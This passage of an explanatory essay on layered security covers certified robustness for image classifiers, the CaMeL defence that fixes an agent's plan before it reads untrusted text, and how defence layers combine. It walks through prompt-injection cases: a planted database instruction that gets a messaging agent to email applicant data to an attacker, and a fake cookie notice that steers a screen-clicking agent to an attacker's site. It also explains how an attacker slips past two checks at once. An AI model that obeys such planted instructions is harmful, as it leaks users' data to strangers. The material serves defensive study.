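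On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of photographs against changes of length up to 0.5, and for 37% against changes of length up to 1. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the 49% figure to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Newer methods may do better. Apart from a small risk that a certificate is wrong, these percentages are lower bounds on accuracy under any attack within the limit, whereas RobustBench's scores are only upper bounds.

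The guarantee covers only tiny changes, though. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 colour values at the usual size, so a change of length 1.16, spread evenly, moves each value by 0.003, which is less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. RobustBench allows changes of length 6 for ImageNet. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who shifts or rotates the picture, which usually changes it by much more than 1.16.

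### Agents that plan before they read

Language-model agents read emails and web pages and can also take actions such as sending messages. Prompt injection works because the model that reads a stranger's text also decides what to do next. Most defences that broke under adaptive attack tried to make the model ignore bad instructions or to detect them. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead fixes the possible actions before the agent reads any untrusted text.

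CaMeL uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second reads outside text and can summarise it or pick out a name, but it can't use any tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be emailed to a colleague. The program fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them, and sends one email. An instruction in the notes to forward everything to a stranger can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email to the program.

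An attacker might still change the data the program uses, such as an address the second model picks out of the notes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. A policy checks these labels before allowing or refusing each action.

Coral recommends a similar approach for advanced AI. She wants a system to use new abilities only after an operator approves them, so that safety doesn't depend on the operator stopping it in time.

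*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard set of simulated office tasks, with "comparable" task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured larger performance losses when several agents worked together. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving every agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the losses occurred because an agent found information mid-task that called for a step its program didn't include.

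They also found that a team of agents can be insecure even when each agent is secure by itself. They told a team of three agents to summarise information about job applicants and send it to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. The database contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent in charge and the database agent both followed their programs, but the agent in charge then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program that sent the message to Julie and also emailed the data to the attacker.

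Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so that the planning model never reads the data. They tested five models, with 949 attacks on each:

| Protection | Average attack success rate | Further loss of completed maintenance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points |
| CaMeL with separate data between agents | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

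The separation matters more than the attacks' success rate of zero, because the attacks also never succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any protection, though stronger ones might well have. The separation should hold against new attacks if the software enforces it correctly. However, the software can miss cases where untrusted text influences a value indirectly, and then label that value as trusted.

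Fixing the plan in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with a branch for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs averaged about 40 branches, versus 4 for office tasks, and the design processed 1.88 times as much text as an unprotected agent. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five. Foerster and colleagues give 57% as the performance their design can retain, but a user who gets only one attempt should expect about half that.

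An attacker can't add a branch to the program but can trick the agent into taking an existing one. In one test, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The program already had a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and was taken to the attacker's website. The policies that protect CaMeL's office tasks don't help much here, because you can't tell what a click will do without looking at what is under it.

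### When layers multiply and when they fail together

A second layer would have kept the Rust vulnerability that Google caught from giving an attacker control. Android's memory allocator puts forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead. These zones don't depend on the program being correct, so the programmer's mistake didn't affect them. Here, q in the formula for the hidden keys was small, so the two layers' failure rates roughly multiplied.

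Two layers of defense can look different but fail for the same reason. Foerster and colleagues added checks to stop fake buttons and notices. One check compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and another used a second model to judge whether the click made sense. But the attacker supplied both the advertisement's image and its code, so he could disguise the code to get past the first check and alter the pixels to get past the second. The second model also raised total text processing to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent.

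The failure rates of independent filters can also stop multiplying when an attacker gets feedback. Suppose two such filters each stop 99% of attempts. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 10,000 attempts to get past both. If the product reveals which filter stopped him, and he can keep whatever got past the first while he works on the second, he needs about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in all. The login form with the timing leak had the same weakness.

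Coral wants one main defence that should hold by itself, with others behind it in case it fails. She compares a row of weak defences to twenty amateur codes applied one after another, which an intern at an intelligence agency would break in an afternoon. But she also says that two true assumptions are better than one false one. If an attacker can flip bits by hammering memory, a design that relies only on seL4's proof is weaker than one that also repairs the flipped bits.

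Removing flaws also makes layers more useful, as Vander Stoep points out, because attackers often have to combine several flaws to get through. Suppose an attack must pass three independent layers, each with a one in two chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use. The attack gets through one time in eight. If safer languages reduce each chance to one in twenty, the attack gets through one time in 8,000.
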